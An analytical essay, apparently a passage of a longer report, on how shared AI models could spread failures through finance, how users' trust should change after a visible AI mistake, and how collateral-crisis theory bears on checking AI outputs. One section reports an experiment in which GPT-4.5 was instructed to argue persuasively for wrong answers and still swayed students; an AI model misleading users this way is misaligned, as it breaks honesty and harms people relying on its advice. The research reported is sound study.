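In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines, banks and hospitals that otherwise had little connection. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual Jackson Hole meeting, Brunnermeier (2026) warns that a flaw in a widely used AI model would likewise hit everyone who depends on it at the same time. He points out that firms in many countries,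 in finance and elsewhere, build on the same few models. The CrowdStrike failure was obvious because the computers stopped, but if a model began taking debt figures from last year's column, every screen would still look normal.

Firms with different AI systems may still make the same mistake if those systems use the same data. Danielsson and Uthemann note that many financial institutions buy their data from companies such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global, and that smaller banks will probably buy their AI from a few vendors. Danielsson and Uthemann fear a "risk monoculture", in which firms that look different judge risks alike. When some traders sell, others normally buy because they think the price has fallen too far, but if all of them read the situation the same way, they all sell.

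Sharing a system also has advantages. A large vendor can afford more testing than a firm of thirty people, and when one customer reports a fault, the vendor can fix it for everyone. A hundred firms that each built their own system might have far more failures in total. Meng assumes that a concentrated AI market makes crises more likely but doesn't estimate by how much. Neither Brunnermeier nor Danielsson and Uthemann measure how much of any industry depends on one model.

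### Losing the way back

Brunnermeier argues that the longer people rely on a new technology, the harder it becomes to go back to the old way of working, as a firm might try to do if its AI system failed. Since drivers began using satellite navigation, maps have become difficult to buy and people have become worse at finding their way without help. As customers switch to digital payments, the cash machines, depots and delivery vans that cash requires disappear, and nobody can rebuild them quickly after a cyberattack. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and people could pay only in cash. Several central banks keep emergency supplies of cash, but no one has an obvious duty to keep analysts who can write credit reports without AI.

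The credit-report firm could become unable to return to its old methods even if its analysts kept all their skills. Suppose it has twenty analysts who each work seven and a half hours a day. At ninety minutes a report, they can write 100 reports a day by hand. With AI drafts and a half-hour check, they can produce 300. If the firm drops the check and its sales grow to 600 reports a day, the same analysts could write only 100 of them by hand or check only 300. To check every report it sells, the firm would have to turn away clients or hire another twenty analysts, and during an industry-wide failure its competitors would be trying to hire analysts too.

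Meng predicts that people in this position will respond to an AI failure by using more AI to fix it, because they have output targets to meet and less skill to meet them with. This adds to their debt and makes the next crisis at least as bad. In the model, this happens when meeting today's target is worth more to them than rebuilding their skill. It doesn't have to happen at a firm whose clients would wait or accept fewer reports at a higher price.

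Even a good fallback is useless if there is no time to switch to it. Danielsson and Uthemann examine this with a model of traders who must decide whether to sell or stay when a shock hits a market. A crisis occurs if the share who sell exceeds the market's strength, a number between 0 and 1. AI traders always get out in time, while human traders manage it only with probability p. If AI traders make up a share μ of the market, a crisis occurs whenever its strength is below

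(c / b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

where c is the cost of staying and b is what a trader who stays receives if there is no crisis. Take c/b as 0.5 and p as 0.6. With only human traders, the market collapses if its strength is below 0.3. With half AI traders the figure is 0.4, and with only AI traders it is 0.5. A market of strength 0.35 would therefore survive a shock if people did all the trading but not if AI did half of it, even though the AI traders in this calculation are no better or worse informed. They only sell faster, which gives everyone else more reason to sell early.

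Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, leaving people little chance to check whether the AI's reading of the market was right. They also expect AI to smooth out small disturbances, making markets look calmer than before in ordinary times. Their model isn't fitted to data, and it describes a race in which those who leave first lose least. Hospitals and credit-report firms aren't in such a race, so they would usually have days to decide what to do about a faulty system, though they might not have enough staff to do so.

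Brunnermeier proposes that central banks add a scenario to their stress tests, in which banks already calculate how they would fare in, say, a deep recession. In the new scenario, a widely used AI model fails, is compromised by an attacker or is suddenly withdrawn. Banks, and the companies that run payments and trading, would have to show that they could switch to a rival model or an earlier version and keep their most important work going. He also wants regulators to keep the cost of switching low, and suggests reserving some markets for human traders as a fallback, though he recognises that splitting up markets can make trading harder in normal times.

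He calls his policy ideas speculative and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers. The test would be most useful for an outage or a withdrawal, when everybody knows the model is unavailable. Switching to a rival helps less if the rival makes the same mistakes, and a bank can't switch away from a fault it hasn't noticed. A fuller test would also plant wrong figures in a model's output without warning the staff, and count how many they caught. The credit-report firm could try both on a small scale. It could switch its system off for a day, and it could put last year's debt figure in a few of Friday afternoon's drafts, then stop those reports before they reached a bank.

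## How one visible failure changes what users believe

Suppose a newspaper reports that a bank lost money because an AI-drafted credit report gave the wrong year's debt. The same news should greatly change some users' opinions of the system and barely change others', depending on what they thought the system might be like beforehand.

### One mistake, two conclusions

An analyst has checked 2,000 of the system's drafts and found a mistake in 10 of them. If she knew almost nothing about the system when she started, she should estimate its error rate at 10/2,000, or 0.50%. If the next draft contains a mistake, her estimate should rise only to 11/2,001, or 0.55%, because that draft is one observation among 2,001.

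A manager at one of the banks also expects 0.5% of the reports to contain a mistake, but for a different reason. He thinks the system is either sound, with mistakes in 0.2% of reports, or flawed, with mistakes in 5%. He puts the chance that it is flawed at 6.25%. (Someone who at first thought both equally likely, and then checked 55 reports without finding a mistake, would arrive at about this figure.) The error rate he expects is therefore

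6.25% × 5% + 93.75% × 0.2% = 0.5%

Then he finds a mistake in a report. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the system is flawed:

(chance that it is flawed × chance of a mistake if it is) / overall chance of a mistake = (6.25% × 5%) / 0.5% = 62.5%

He now expects an error rate of 62.5% × 5% + 37.5% × 0.2% = 3.2%. His estimate has passed the 0.85% at which checking becomes worthwhile in Lijo's example, while the analyst's has not.

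| | Before | After one mistake | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's estimate of the error rate | 0.50% | 0.55% | 0.60% |
| Manager's chance that the system is flawed | 6.25% | 62.5% | 97.7% |
| Manager's expected error rate | 0.5% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

Long experience protects the analyst's opinion only while she is sure she is still using the same system. If the supplier updated the model last week, and she thinks there is a 6.25% chance that the update made it flawed, one mistake should alarm her as much as it alarms the manager, because her 2,000 drafts are evidence only about the old version.

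### Why the kind of mistake matters more than its size

The manager's opinion changes so much because a flawed system is 25 times as likely as a sound one to make the mistake he found. The cost of the mistake doesn't affect the calculation. Suppose that one in ten mistakes from either kind of system costs a bank more than £1 million. A flawed system then makes such mistakes in 0.5% of reports and a sound one in 0.02%. The ratio is still 25, so finding one of these mistakes also takes his estimate to 62.5%.

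The manager can learn more from a harmless mistake. Suppose a report names a company director who appears nowhere in the filings, and that flawed systems invent a name in one report in a hundred, while sound ones do so in one in ten thousand. Even if the mistake loses no money, the chance that the system is flawed rises to 87%. The cost of a mistake matters for what the manager should do next, but it should change his opinion of the system only if a larger share of flawed systems' mistakes are expensive than of sound systems' mistakes.

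How he hears about the mistake also matters. If he learns only that someone found at least one mistake among 2,000 reports, he has learned almost nothing, because a sound system would produce at least one 98% of the time. The chance that the system is flawed rises from 6.25% to about 6.4%. News of a single failure in a widely used product should therefore change opinion very little, unless the story explains why the failure happened or how common it is. News that the system reads the wrong column whenever two years appear side by side is much worse than news that a bank lost £1 million.

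The manager might also doubt the news. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, analyse people who follow Bayes' rule but aren't sure that their information is what it appears to be. In their example, a work acquaintance emails to ask for money, and the request is so improbable that it suggests a scam.

Suppose the manager hears of the mistake from a client and thinks there is a 90% chance that the client is reliable. He believes an unreliable client would complain about 1% of reports, whatever their quality. His estimate of the chance that the system is flawed then rises to 52%, rather than the 62.5% he would reach if he trusted the client completely. Now suppose the client instead complains of a mistake that is ten times rarer in both flawed and sound systems. With complete trust, the manager would still reach 62.5%, but his estimate is now only 24% because the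 complaint is more likely to be false. A report of a rare failure can therefore reduce trust less than a report of a common one until somebody confirms it.

Someone who has never imagined that the system could be flawed assigns that possibility a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise. Noor and Yang discuss a 2012 model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva in which people apply Bayes' rule unless something sufficiently unlikely happens, in which case they rethink their starting beliefs. The model may describe a client who had assumed that an analyst read every report.

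### A consensus that rests on two trials

Users also learn from each other's choices. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that sensible people who copy one another can all reach the same conclusion from very little information. They called this an informational cascade.

In a simple version of their model, firms decide one after another whether to buy an AI system that is as likely to be bad as good. Each firm runs a private trial, which is right 70% of the time. It can also see what earlier firms decided, but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the firm follows its own trial.

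If the first two firms have good trials and buy, the chance that the system is good rises to 84.5%. A bad trial at the third firm would lower this only to 70%, so the third firm buys even if its trial goes badly, and so does every firm after it. Others can no longer learn anything about these firms' trials from their purchases, so after a hundred purchases the public evidence still amounts to two good trials.

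Now suppose the firms learn of a mistake like the one the manager found, which a bad system is 25 times as likely to make as a good one. The chance that the system is good drops to 18%. Even a firm whose own trial went well should put it at only 34%, so every firm now rejects the system. Much weaker public evidence, worth no more than one bad trial, would make the firms with bad trials stop buying. But if all hundred firms had published their results and 70 of the trials had been good, neither piece of news would have made a practical difference. Biswas describes the consensus in such a cascade as "confident but fragile".

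Real firms keep learning about a system after they buy it, so if its faults showed within days, the hundred firms would soon have far more than two trials to go on. They stay ignorant when the faults are hard to see and nobody checks, as with the debt figures in credit reports. The argument also applies only to firms that copy others because they think the others know something. A firm that dropped its checks to match a competitor's prices wasn't relying on the competitor's judgement, so bad news about the system doesn't remove the firm's reason for copying.

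### When a failure hurts rivals and when it helps them

The manager could switch to reports from a firm that uses a different AI system. Suppose he had the same expectations of it, an error rate of 0.5% and a 6.25% chance that it was flawed. His view of it now should depend on whether the two systems run on the same underlying model.

| Chance that both products run on the same model | Chance that the rival is flawed | Rival's expected error rate |
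|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 0.5% |
| One half | 34% | 1.85% |
| Certain | 62.5% | 3.2% |

If two competing products have nothing in common, customers respond to a failure in one by switching to the other, whose expected error rate is still 0.5%, compared with 3.2% for the product that failed. If the products share a model, switching doesn't help, and both lose customers to anyone who still writes reports by hand. When customers aren't sure whether the products share a model, they trust the rival less than before but more than the product that failed. The rival then loses customers who can do without AI-drafted reports, but gains some of the failed product's customers who still need them.

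In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated in emissions tests. Rüdiger Bachmann, Gabriel Ehrlich and colleagues found that the scandal reduced other German carmakers' sales in the United States. Some buyers switched to them from Volkswagen, but the harm to the shared reputation of German cars outweighed that gain. AI products may be more exposed to this kind of harm because many of them run on the same few models, and customers often can't tell which model a product uses.

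Customers who don't know what is inside a product may judge it by its label. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the type of product and the label researchers gave the AI. So after one product fails, a rival's losses could depend partly on whether it advertised its reports as "AI-powered".

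### Forecasts that people saw go wrong

Few people calculate with Bayes' rule, so users may react to a failure more or less strongly than the rule implies. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's mistakes. Across five studies, more than 2,300 participants and a statistical model forecast real outcomes, either business students' performance or US states' rank by number of departing air passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

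Four of the studies randomly assigned participants to see how accurate the model's past forecasts were, how accurate a person's were, both, or neither, before choosing which to bet on. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the passenger task. Even so, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, and this included most groups that had seen it outperform the person. Seeing a person's mistakes didn't significantly reduce the share who bet on the person.

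In *Algorithm Aversion*, a short review of the paper, Kluver reports that roughly 60–70% of those who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with roughly 20–40% of those who had. The drop was smaller in the biggest study among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. In that group, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

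The same study asked how many of the 50 states the model and the participant would each rank exactly right.

| | Expected by those who had seen no forecasts | Expected by those who had seen both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

Participants were right to lower their expectations of the model after seeing its results, since they had started out far too optimistic and were still too optimistic afterwards. They still expected the model's forecasts to be more accurate than their own. Their costly mistake was in choosing which forecasts to bet on. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the person bet on the person, especially if they had seen the model's results.

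The experiments are a poor guide to how people react to one failure after a long good record. Participants were new to the model, and in the student task they saw 15 forecasts that were off by about 23 percentile points on average. Nobody saw the model perform without mistakes, so the studies can't fully separate the effect of seeing mistakes from the effect of seeing the model perform at all.

### Replications and contrary results

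The largest of the five studies, with 1,036 participants, repeated the first passenger study. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it because they had obtained some weaker results in similar earlier studies, and they found the effect again. In another of the five, participants chose between the model and a stranger. The effect persisted, although participants seemed readier to bet on the model when the alternative wasn't their own forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

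Several experiments in Irlenbusch's survey suggest otherwise. Filiz and colleagues found that people became less averse to an algorithm as they learned from experience and feedback how well it performed. Chevrier and colleagues found that people chose between forecasters mainly on expected earnings, not on how often or how badly each had erred. Germann and Merkle found no general aversion to algorithms among people choosing who should invest their money, though they had trouble distinguishing skill from luck. Ivanova-Stenzel found that people made too little use of better-performing agents, whether human or AI, which suggests that they wanted to keep control and had no particular objection to machines.

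These results may be compatible with the original ones. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* also got feedback, but on only 10 or 15 forecasts, and they then chose a forecaster only once. Someone who makes the choice repeatedly has more chances to learn that dropping the better forecaster leads to worse results.

Aversion also depends on the task. MIT Sloan summarised a meta-analysis, co-authored by one of its researchers, of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI to humans when they considered it more capable and the task didn't need a personal touch, as in MIT Sloan's example of predicting a product's sales. But a general preference for people over AI differs from a reaction to an AI's mistake, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about what happens after a failure.

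### When a language model keeps being wrong

Language models can produce arguments for their answers, unlike statistical forecasts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to discount a model that gives persuasive arguments for wrong answers. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. For the first four questions, the assigned answers were all correct, half correct or all wrong, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student answered again and was then told the correct answer.

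| Model's record over the first four questions | Students who adopted its answer on question 1 | Question 4 | Final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The percentages cover only conversations in which the model disagreed with the student. Students were very sure of their answers to the first four questions and unsure about the last, which probably explains why they were easier to persuade on that one. If they had switched at random, about 40% would have adopted the model's answer. So even after four mistakes in a row, the model could still persuade some of them. Each question had only two possible answers, so a student who had concluded that the model was always wrong could have got the last question right by choosing the opposite answer.

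The students noticed the mistakes. Those with the model that was always wrong rated how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the model that was always right. But they couldn't tell whether the model was making honest errors or following instructions to mislead them, and rated the two explanations almost equally likely. They therefore lacked the information they needed to predict how it would behave next.

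Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling students the correct answers. The model's record then made no reliable difference to how often students adopted its answers. Across their experiments without feedback, people adopted a consistently wrong model's answer 48% of the time and a consistently right model's answer 38% of the time. An analyst who forwards reports unread is in the same situation, and a visible failure may be the first feedback she has had in months.

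In another of their experiments, which did give feedback, people followed language models more often than human advisers (83% of the time versus 65%). A good record also increased people's reliance on the models more than on the humans. This is nearly the reverse of algorithm aversion, but the experiment compared good records with mixed ones and didn't include an adviser who was always wrong. The exact percentages from the first experiment may not carry over to ordinary use, because its participants were undergraduates talking to a since-withdrawn OpenAI model that had been instructed to persuade them.

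The type of mistake also affects how people respond. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) collected reactions to different chatbot errors. Of the responses to a hallucination (an invented statement presented as fact), 18% expressed distrust, compared with 9% for an ordinary factual error. Yet people were no more likely to call the hallucination a major error (8% compared with 9%). This fits the idea that a failure of any size damages trust by revealing something about the system, though the errors may have differed in other ways.

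### How fast trust comes back

Each report that the bank manager checks and finds correct is slight evidence that the system is sound. After one mistake, he would need to check about 65 correct reports in a row to bring his estimated probability that the system is unsound from 62.5% back down to the original 6.25%. At half an hour per check, that would take nearly 33 hours. Reports he doesn't check can't restore his confidence, because a report with an unnoticed mistake looks the same to him as a correct one.

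People in experiments can recover their trust faster. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people repeatedly rated their trust in a robot. Just before the fifth rating, the robot did something to break their trust, and the ratings fell sharply. By the ninth, people who had heard the robot explain itself had almost returned to their earlier level of trust (an average of 7.89), while those who got no explanation had only partly recovered (6.21). But the experiment was short, and a robot whose behaviour people can watch isn't much like a language model whose mistakes are hidden.

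Chatbots can repair trust by correcting themselves. Participants in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tended to see a corrected error as an honest mistake made with incomplete information, not as a sign of incompetence. Some of them still trusted the chatbot less than they had before the error. Feeling connected to the chatbot made a correction more effective, but only if the same chatbot delivered it.

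An explanation or correction can be evidence that a system is sound if sound systems are more likely than flawed ones to provide one. But a flawed system may be able to apologise just as fluently. In that case, the apology should leave the manager's estimate at 62.5%, even if it reassures him, and trust that recovers within minutes may be unjustified.

### Losing trust without using the system less

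People who say they trust a system less after a failure don't always use it less. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants described a significant loss of trust because of hallucinations, 20% a minor one and 49% none. Participants also described changing how they used the systems, but one said that the experience had made them "a bit suspicious" and that they still used ChatGPT as much as before. The study had no usage records to check these accounts against, and some participants seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example.

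Jones and colleagues observed a similar gap. Students given the consistently wrong model rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just adopted its answer to the final question.

*Algorithm Aversion* found the opposite gap, with people turning away from the model more than their loss of confidence in it could explain. The two experiments offered different alternatives to the model. Participants who rejected the forecasting model could use their own forecasts instead, and they had to choose one or the other for every forecast that counted. Students who rejected the language model's answer had only a guess of their own that they had little faith in.

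People may also avoid a system they trust. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker whose employer is trying to judge his skill. A highly skilled worker can beat the algorithm and should use his own forecast, whereas a less skilled one should pass on the algorithm's. But passing it on suggests low skill, so the less skilled worker sometimes overrides the algorithm even though he knows it is more accurate. An employer who saw only how often he overrode the algorithm would wrongly conclude that he distrusted it.

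The credit-report firm therefore can't predict from a survey of its clients how many orders it will lose after the newspaper story. Steady orders also don't show that clients still trust it, because a bank that has lost confidence may keep buying as many reports as before and have its own staff check the debt figures against the filings.

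## When a change of belief ends use and when it only brings back checking

After the newspaper story, a bank can stop buying AI-drafted credit reports, check each one against the filings, or carry on as before. Lenders who begin to doubt the assets behind their loans can likewise inspect the assets, lend less or refuse to lend. Economists have explained why a small piece of bad news sometimes makes many lenders want to inspect at once, and why that can leave sound borrowers without funding.

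### Lending against land that nobody inspects

Gorton and Ordoñez developed the theory in *Collateral Crises* (2012, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) to explain why the financial crisis of 2007–08 was so severe when the losses on the assets that set it off were fairly small. By February 2011, investors had lost only 0.17% of the $1.9 trillion they had put into top-rated bonds backed by risky "subprime" mortgages. Yet Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank, testified that 12 of the country's 13 most important financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two.

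In the model, a firm wants to borrow an amount K for a project that succeeds with probability q. The firm could hide the project's earnings from a lender, but it can't hide land, so it pledges a plot as collateral, which the lender takes if the firm doesn't repay. The plot is valuable if there is oil under it and worthless if there isn't. Everyone agrees that the probability of oil is p. Drilling to find out costs γ.

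Suppose a lender lends without drilling, on terms that let it break even on average. It loses the whole loan if the land is bad and the project also fails, so its expected loss from bad land is (1 − p)(1 − q)K. By drilling first and refusing loans against bad land, it could avoid that loss. Drilling isn't worth the cost as long as

K < γ / ((1 − p)(1 − q))

A loan below this limit is information-insensitive. In Gorton and Ordoñez's numerical example, a full-size project needs a loan of 7 units, drilling costs 0.35 and projects succeed 60% of the time. Each unit invested earns an average of 0.8 units above its cost, so a full loan adds 5.6 units to output. The table applies their formulas to three levels of confidence in the land.

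| Chance that the land is good | Largest loan that doesn't lead to drilling | What the firm does | Average net output per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 10.9 | Borrows 7 without drilling | 5.6 |
| 85% | 5.8 | Borrows 5.8 to avoid drilling | 4.7 |
| 80% | 4.4 | Accepts drilling, then borrows 7 if the land is good and nothing if it is bad | 4.1 |

Output falls in the lower rows even though the projects are as good as before. At 85%, the firm borrows less so that the lender has no reason to drill. At 80%, it would have to cut its borrowing so much to avoid this that it prefers to pay for the drilling and risk a bad result.

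### Why a long boom makes the same shock worse

At the start of Gorton and Ordoñez's simulation, lenders know which land is good. In each period, every plot has a 10% chance of a hidden change, after which it has a 92% chance of being good. If nobody drills, lenders know the quality of only 35% of the land after ten periods and less than 1% after fifty.

This growing ignorance raises output. Firms with land that everyone knew was bad couldn't borrow at first. Once nobody can tell their land from the rest, they get loans too and invest them in projects as good as anyone else's. Average net output per firm rises from about 5.2 to 5.6, which is the model's version of a credit boom.

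Then a shock turns a tenth of the good land bad, and nobody knows which plots. Land that lenders had known to be good still has a 90% chance of being good, which is enough for a full loan without drilling. For land of unknown quality, the chance falls from 92% to 83%, and lenders start to drill. In the model, the shock reduces net output by about 10% if it comes after five quiet periods and by about 23% if it comes after fifty, because by then nearly all of the land is of unknown quality.

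A shock that turns only 3% of the good land bad has no effect on lending, even after a long boom. If 9% turns bad, firms borrow less to avoid drilling. Output falls about as much as it does after the 10% shock, but it recovers more slowly. Drilling shows which firms have good land, so those firms can borrow in full again, whereas without drilling lenders stay wary of all the land until its average quality recovers.

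Nobody in this model becomes overconfident, as people in Meng's model do when nothing goes wrong. Each lender is right not to drill during the boom, given the amount at stake in a single loan. But lenders and firms consider only the current period, even though the result of drilling stays useful until the land changes.

Gorton and Ordoñez therefore consider a planner who cares about later periods. This planner would decide as if drilling cost only γ(1 − βλ), where β is the weight given to the next period and λ is the chance that a plot stays the same. With their example's λ of 0.9 and a β of 0.95, drilling would count at less than 15% of its actual cost. The planner would inspect more kinds of land than lenders do, but wouldn't always remove the danger of a crisis. When 92% of the land is good, inspecting all of it would immediately cut off credit to the 8% of firms with bad land. The planner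 may prefer to keep those firms' output and accept the risk of a later crisis.

### Fear of someone who knows more

Lenders may also pull back because they think someone else has inspected the collateral. *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020) considers a bank that has made a loan and now needs cash. The bank offers the loan as collateral to an investor, such as a hedge fund, that is better at investigating it. While neither side has a reason to investigate, they can trade easily because each knows the other is equally ignorant.

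Bad public news can make it worthwhile for the investor to investigate. The bank then has to worry that the investor will accept the deal only when it is bad for the bank. The bank can offer a deal so small that investigating isn't worthwhile, or it can offer the full deal and risk a refusal. In both cases trade falls suddenly, in the first case even though nobody has investigated.

*The Information View of Financial Crises*, a review by Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2019), explains why lenders in this position cut the size of a loan instead of charging more interest. Suppose a loan pays back nothing if it defaults and investigating it costs $1,000. If the risk of default is 0.1%, the lender has no reason to investigate a loan of up to $1 million. If the risk doubles, the limit falls to $500,000. A higher interest rate would make up for the extra defaults, but someone could still profit by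 finding out which loans would default.

Constant inspection has drawbacks too. Before the American Civil War, hundreds of US banks issued their own notes, and a merchant would look up an unfamiliar one in a printed guide. He might also hold it up to the light to look for pinholes. Banks filed notes on pins, so a note with many holes had often been in a bank and was probably genuine.

### What lenders did in 2007–08 and afterwards

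As the theory predicts, lenders sharply cut the amount they lent during the crisis. Dang and colleagues report that asset-backed commercial paper, short-term borrowing against bundles of loans, fell from $1.2 trillion to about $420 billion. Banks also borrowed overnight against bonds. If a lender advances $90 against $100 of bonds, the "haircut" is 10%, and for some kinds of collateral it rose to 100%, which meant no loan. But Gorton and Ordoñez report that the strongest banks could still borrow against corporate bonds with no haircut until after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the haircut then rose only slightly.

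Other evidence suggests that inspection increased, whereas smaller loans alone don't show that anyone inspected the collateral. Dang and colleagues describe work by Brancati and Macchiavelli, who found that when the crisis began, firms assigned more analysts to cover banks and the analysts' forecasts came closer together. During the European debt crisis of 2011, Gallagher and colleagues counted visits to the web pages where US money market funds file their accounts. Visits rose steeply, almost entirely for funds with mainly professional investors, and those funds also lost the most money to withdrawals.

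Inspection didn't always close a market. Pérignon, Thesmar and Vuillemey studied certificates of deposit, a form of short-term bank borrowing, in Europe from 2008 to 2014. Lenders stopped funding some banks, which tended to do worse afterwards, but other banks went on borrowing and the market as a whole never froze. Foley-Fisher, Gorton and Verani (2024), in *Adverse Selection Dynamics in Privately Produced Safe Debt Markets*, studied supposedly safe bonds based on loans to risky companies. When the pandemic began, investigating these bonds became profitable for some traders, and others then risked trading with someone better informed.

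The people who proposed the theory also wrote the review that supplies much of this evidence, and they acknowledge that some of the findings go beyond their model. The model doesn't distinguish between expert and ordinary investors, for example, or explain why individual banks lose their funding. The fall in lending also fits older theories, including one in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to. The extra analysts and the visits to fund accounts are better evidence of a switch to inspection, since a depositor who only feared other depositors would have little reason to read the accounts.

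### Two uses of the same AI system

No published model seems to apply this theory directly to AI outputs. Meng borrows the word "collateral" but uses it for people's own skills. Hila expects users who come to see a model as unreliable, for one kind of task or for all of them, to settle into a new strategy, but doesn't calculate which one. A simple example can show what the reasoning about collateral would imply for AI.

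Suppose an American company uses one AI system for two jobs, sorting invoices into tax categories and extracting payment terms from contracts. A correct output saves v compared with doing the job by hand. A wrong output that someone uses costs L. A full check costs γ and catches any mistake, in which case an employee does the job by hand and the AI has saved nothing. The company either checks an output fully or doesn't check it at all. If e is the error rate, an average output is worth

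(1 − e) × v − e × L without a check

(1 − e) × v − γ with a check

Checking is better when the chance of an error times the loss it causes, e × L, is greater than the cost of checking, γ. This is the same condition as the lender's. If L is $400 and γ is $5, checking is better when the error rate is above 1.25%.

The company at first expects an error rate of 0.5%, so it checks nothing. Then a failure raises its estimate to 3.2%, much as a single mistake made the bank manager suspect that the system might be flawed. A correct output saves $4.50 on an invoice and $12 on a contract.

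| Expected value of one output | Invoices | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure, unchecked | $2.48 | $9.94 |
| After the failure, unchecked | −$8.44 | −$1.18 |
| After the failure, with a $5 check | −$0.64 | $6.62 |
| After the failure, with a $13 check | −$8.64 | −$1.38 |

The company stops using AI for invoices because checking an output costs more than a correct one saves. It keeps using AI for contracts but checks every output, which makes each one worth about a third less.

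Both jobs had the same error rate, cost per mistake and loss of trust. Their outcomes differ because AI saves more than the price of a check on a contract but less than that on an invoice. The company would give up checked AI for contracts only if it expected more than 58% of the outputs to be wrong. Checked AI would lose money on invoices even if it made no mistakes, so the company would use AI there only without checks, and only while it believed the error rate was below about 1.1%.

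The same failure might not change anything at another company. An analyst there who had already checked 2,000 drafts and found few mistakes would barely raise her estimate, so she should carry on with both jobs unchecked.

### When everyone wants a check at once

A visible failure can make checks more expensive just when companies want them. If many companies try to hire the few people who can read contracts, the price of a check might rise from $5 to $13. The contract job then loses money with or without checks, so the company stops using AI for it until the price falls below about $11.60. The price can also rise inside a single company. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer's time becomes more valuable as drafts pile up.

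A more valuable job could go on without checks. Suppose a correct output saves $20 and the other numbers stay the same. If a check costs $13, checking pays only when the error rate is above 3.25%, and the company now expects 3.2%. An unchecked output is worth $6.56 and a checked one $6.36, so the company should keep using the AI without checks. A shortage of checkers could therefore end some uses of AI while others continue unchecked, even though the company now expects over six times as many mistakes as before.

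The invoice job ends abruptly partly because of the assumption that a check is all or nothing. Suppose that $1 of checking finds 63% of the mistakes and $2 finds 86%, as on the search curve that Lijo uses. The best check for an invoice then costs about $2.55 and misses 8% of the mistakes. Each output is worth about 80 cents, so the company would keep using AI for invoices and check them briefly. A company is most likely to stop using AI for a task suddenly when a quick check catches few of the mistakes, as when someone can confirm a plausible figure only by going through a long file.

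### Why an abandoned use may not come back

By checking contracts, the company also learns how often the system is wrong. If the next 37 outputs are all correct, the error rate it expects from the system falls below 1.25% and it can stop checking. Those 37 checks cost $185. Once the company stops using AI for invoices, it gets no such evidence about them, so it might never go back, even if the system was reliable and the mistake was bad luck. In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, lending also recovers sooner when lenders inspect the land than when they merely lend less.

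A company that looked further ahead would test the system on more invoices before giving up. Each checked invoice loses about 60 cents at first, so checking a hundred would cost less than $65. There is roughly a 31% chance that all hundred would be correct. If they were, the expected error rate would be about 0.26%, and each later invoice would be worth $3.46 unchecked. The company would then gain about $3,100 on another 900 invoices, and the chance of that gain makes the tests worthwhile even though each one loses money on its own.

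This is the planner's argument for inspecting more, because what the company learns today stays useful later. The argument also depends on how long the lesson lasts. If the supplier replaced the model every month and the company sorted only a hundred invoices a month, the tests would be out of date as soon as they were finished, and giving up would be sensible.

### When workers keep using a system they distrust

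An employee who bears only $30 of the $400 loss gains nothing from a $5 check until the error rate reaches nearly 17%. If she reads about the failure and comes to believe that 3.2% of outputs are wrong, she still has no reason to change what she does.

Tenev (2025), in *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption*, offers another reason why use may continue. He applies his model to both AI and the financial crisis, which makes it the closest published model to the comparison between them. In the model, a manager wants workers to test a new technology before they use it. A good technology raises their output, but with a bad one they produce nothing. The manager can't see who tested the technology. She can sack workers whose output fails, but each replacement is harder to find and costs more than the last.

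In Tenev's model, a worker who is among the few with access to a technology will test it, since the manager can easily replace her if it fails. If everyone has access, the manager can't afford to replace them all, and the workers know this and skip the tests. At the credit-report firm, for example, a manager could sack two analysts for sending out wrong figures, but not all twenty. A technology may therefore be less thoroughly tested because so many people use it. Even workers who discover that it is flawed may go on using it, because it brings them higher pay and they don't expect to lose their jobs.

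Tenev's financial example is a formula that traders used to price mortgage bonds before 2008. He cites interviews by MacKenzie and Spears, who found that dissatisfaction with it was widespread among practitioners as early as 2006. The formula stayed in use despite this, and traders who preferred a different one had trouble persuading their firms' risk controllers that their positions were safe.

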